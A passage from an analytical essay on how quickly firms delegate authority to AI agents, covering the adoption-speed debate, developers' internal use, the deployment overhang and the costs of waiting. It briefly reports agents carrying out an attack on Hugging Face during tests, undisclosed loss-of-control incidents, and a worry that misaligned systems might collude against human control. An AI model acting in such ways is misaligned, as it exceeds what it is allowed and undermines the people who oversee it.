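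Agent developers seem to do somewhat better before release. Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents, and took this as a sign that teams experiment with autonomy and then cut back. But they compared different systems at one point in time, so the comparison can't show whether any team learned from its experiments or loosened a limit after good results.

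A firm can learn a good deal about its own invoice agent while it waits to delegate, but it will learn much less about other firms' agents because lessons spread poorly between organizations. According to California's complaint, OpenAI kept most of its loss-of-control incidents private, and Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI are running late. Insurers could become a good source of loss data because they see claims from thousands of firms, but they have little claims history so far, and those that exclude AI losses have less reason to collect the data.

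### The debate over the speed of adoption

How much time caution gains depends on how fast agents would spread without it. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption is slow wherever errors have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

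Their argument also applies to work where nobody's life is at risk. An organization has to change its routines before it benefits from a new technology, and much of what it needs to know isn't written down. American factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. On this view, organizational barriers are one part of a slow process that gives institutions time to adapt.

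The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster AI progress, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution's involvement. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also rejects the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in months, the cars' long training shows only that current AI needs a lot of data, which may change.

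Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. The doctors were consulting a chatbot, and none of the figures shows an agent with permission to order a drug. Formal authority can therefore spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while real authority moves quickly to the chatbot that doctors consult before deciding. Hours of use are a poor measure of real authority because, as the AI Futures Project points out, a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

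The driving argument is weaker as an answer to people who want time for oversight. Agents might learn much faster from less data, but managers, auditors and judges would still learn at their current speed, so they would find it even harder to keep up.

Narayanan addressed similar objections in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. He holds that agents will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organizations. He also thinks that how much harm errors do explains much of where agents work well. Someone can check a research tool's report, while a shopping agent spends money, so its errors do more harm. He accepts that his view could be wrong. It would count against his view if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks, and he would find a shopping agent reliable enough to trust "super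 convincing" even if it were slow and expensive.

Cotra thinks the timing of AI's effect on jobs is a separate question from the timing of the first serious harm. The most cautious hospitals and law firms determine when AI has changed every job, but the first serious harm could come much earlier, from someone who isn't held back by regulation or professional caution.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit to study these bottlenecks. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and say that slowing down "can buy valuable time." But they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If slow clinical trials hold back new drugs, they want to ask how to make the trials faster.

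They also describe a widening gap between tasks where anyone can verify success and open-ended ones. Agents have produced machine-checked mathematical proofs, but expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote for one of their tests. A long ban on letting agents reconcile bank statements is hard to defend, because a firm can find out within weeks whether an agent does this correctly, but it may need years to find out whether an agent chooses good suppliers.

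### Uneven barriers

AI developers face few of the barriers that hold back their customers. A developer using its own model doesn't have to vet a supplier, negotiate a contract or follow a vendor's terms, and its own engineers set the permissions. The AI Futures Project argues that adoption matters most inside these companies, because they can use AI to speed up AI research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

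Slower delegation at ordinary firms does little to reduce the risk from agents that AI developers run themselves. An insurance company that keeps its agents on a $500 limit gains time to deal with bad payments, but no customer's purchasing rule could have postponed the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during OpenAI's own tests. Customers' caution might slow developers by reducing their revenue, but it could also mislead officials, who may see few powerful agents in ordinary offices and conclude that they have plenty of time.

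Cotra fears that developers will apply AI almost entirely to building better AI, so that the rest of the world sees little until the effects arrive all at once. Narayanan expects the effects outside AI companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them. But when Cotra asked him to imagine looking inside the companies and finding that AI systems had quickly won wide deference, handled procurement decisions and moved significant sums of money, he said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his mind. He also supported making companies open enough for outsiders to check.

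Outsiders have begun to assess automated AI research at developers, with mixed results. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from such research and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own model use, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR later published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic as of October 2026. Regular assessments like this would do more to give people time to oversee developers than any approval step at the developers' customers.

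### A sudden release of the overhang

If agents keep improving while their authority stays the same, the deployment overhang grows. Firms might then close it gradually, or a single decision might close much of it in a day.

Spreading out adoption limits the early losses from faults that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose 1,000 firms will each let the same agent pay bills on its own, and the agent has a hidden fault that the first firms to use it need a week to find. If the firms start at an even pace over two years, about ten are exposed in that week, but if they all start on the same day, all 1,000 are exposed and the early losses are about a hundred times as large.

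Suppliers can cause a release like this by changing a default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent from user approval to an automated check, which applied to anyone who kept the default. This was probably an improvement, since the check had stopped far more dangerous commands than people had in Anthropic's test. The company also followed the right order by testing the check before giving the agent more freedom.

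Still, the supplier did the testing, judged the results and changed the setting, while its customers mostly just had to notice the change. Because customers share the same automated check, a bad command that gets past it once may get past it everywhere. If 1,000 tired reviewers each missed most bad commands, they would still miss somewhat different ones. A supplier could reduce the risk of a shared failure by switching 1% of users first, then 10%, and publishing what went wrong at each stage.

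Narayanan makes a related argument against some safety measures in his debate with Cotra. If a measure keeps a danger out completely and then fails, people face the full problem without having built up an "immune system" against smaller versions. A firm that bans agents for three years and then adopts the best one available would have clerks who had never caught an agent's mistake and auditors who had never read an agent's log. Cotra doubts that gradual exposure is enough, because powerful misaligned systems might work together to undermine human control. Practice with today's invoice agents would be poor preparation for that, though it would help with most of the ways an invoice agent is likely to fail next year.

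### What waiting costs

A single firm can easily estimate the cost of delay. Suppose an agent would save $25,000 a month in wages but cause $200,000 a year in errors, and testing it for six months before using it would cut those errors to $80,000 a year. Waiting forgoes $150,000 in savings and avoids $100,000 in errors, for a net cost of $50,000. After that, the reduction in errors saves $10,000 a month, so the firm recovers the $50,000 in five months. If the firm learns nothing from the testing, it loses the $50,000.

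The benefit also depends on how long the lesson stays useful. A lesson such as phoning suppliers about changed bank details applies to any model. But if the firm learned only the habits of one model, and the vendor replaces that model three months later, the firm recovers $30,000 of its $50,000.

Forecasts of the savings may be too high. In the Harvard survey, companies that had benefited from agents generally reported smaller gains than they had expected, although 72% of all respondents still thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were more enthusiastic and said that even agents that took minutes worked ten times faster than people. Those teams had succeeded in deploying an agent, so their experience probably overstates what an average firm gives up by waiting.

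Much of the harm from delay falls on people outside the organization. A patient waits longer for insurance approval, or someone who can't afford a lawyer goes without advice. Kapoor and colleagues mention self-driving cars because every year of resistance to cars that drive more safely than people means some avoidable crashes. These losses seldom appear in an incident report. A firm investigates when its agent pays a thief, but nobody investigates a hospital that processed approvals a month late because its agent was still under review. An organization that learns only from its incidents will therefore tend to wait too long to delegate.

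A firm can usually give an agent partial authority. If it let the invoice agent pay bills under $500 during the six months of testing, it would get part of the savings and learn from real payments. It would learn less about forged invoices for $40,000, because thieves have little reason to send those to an agent that can't pay them.
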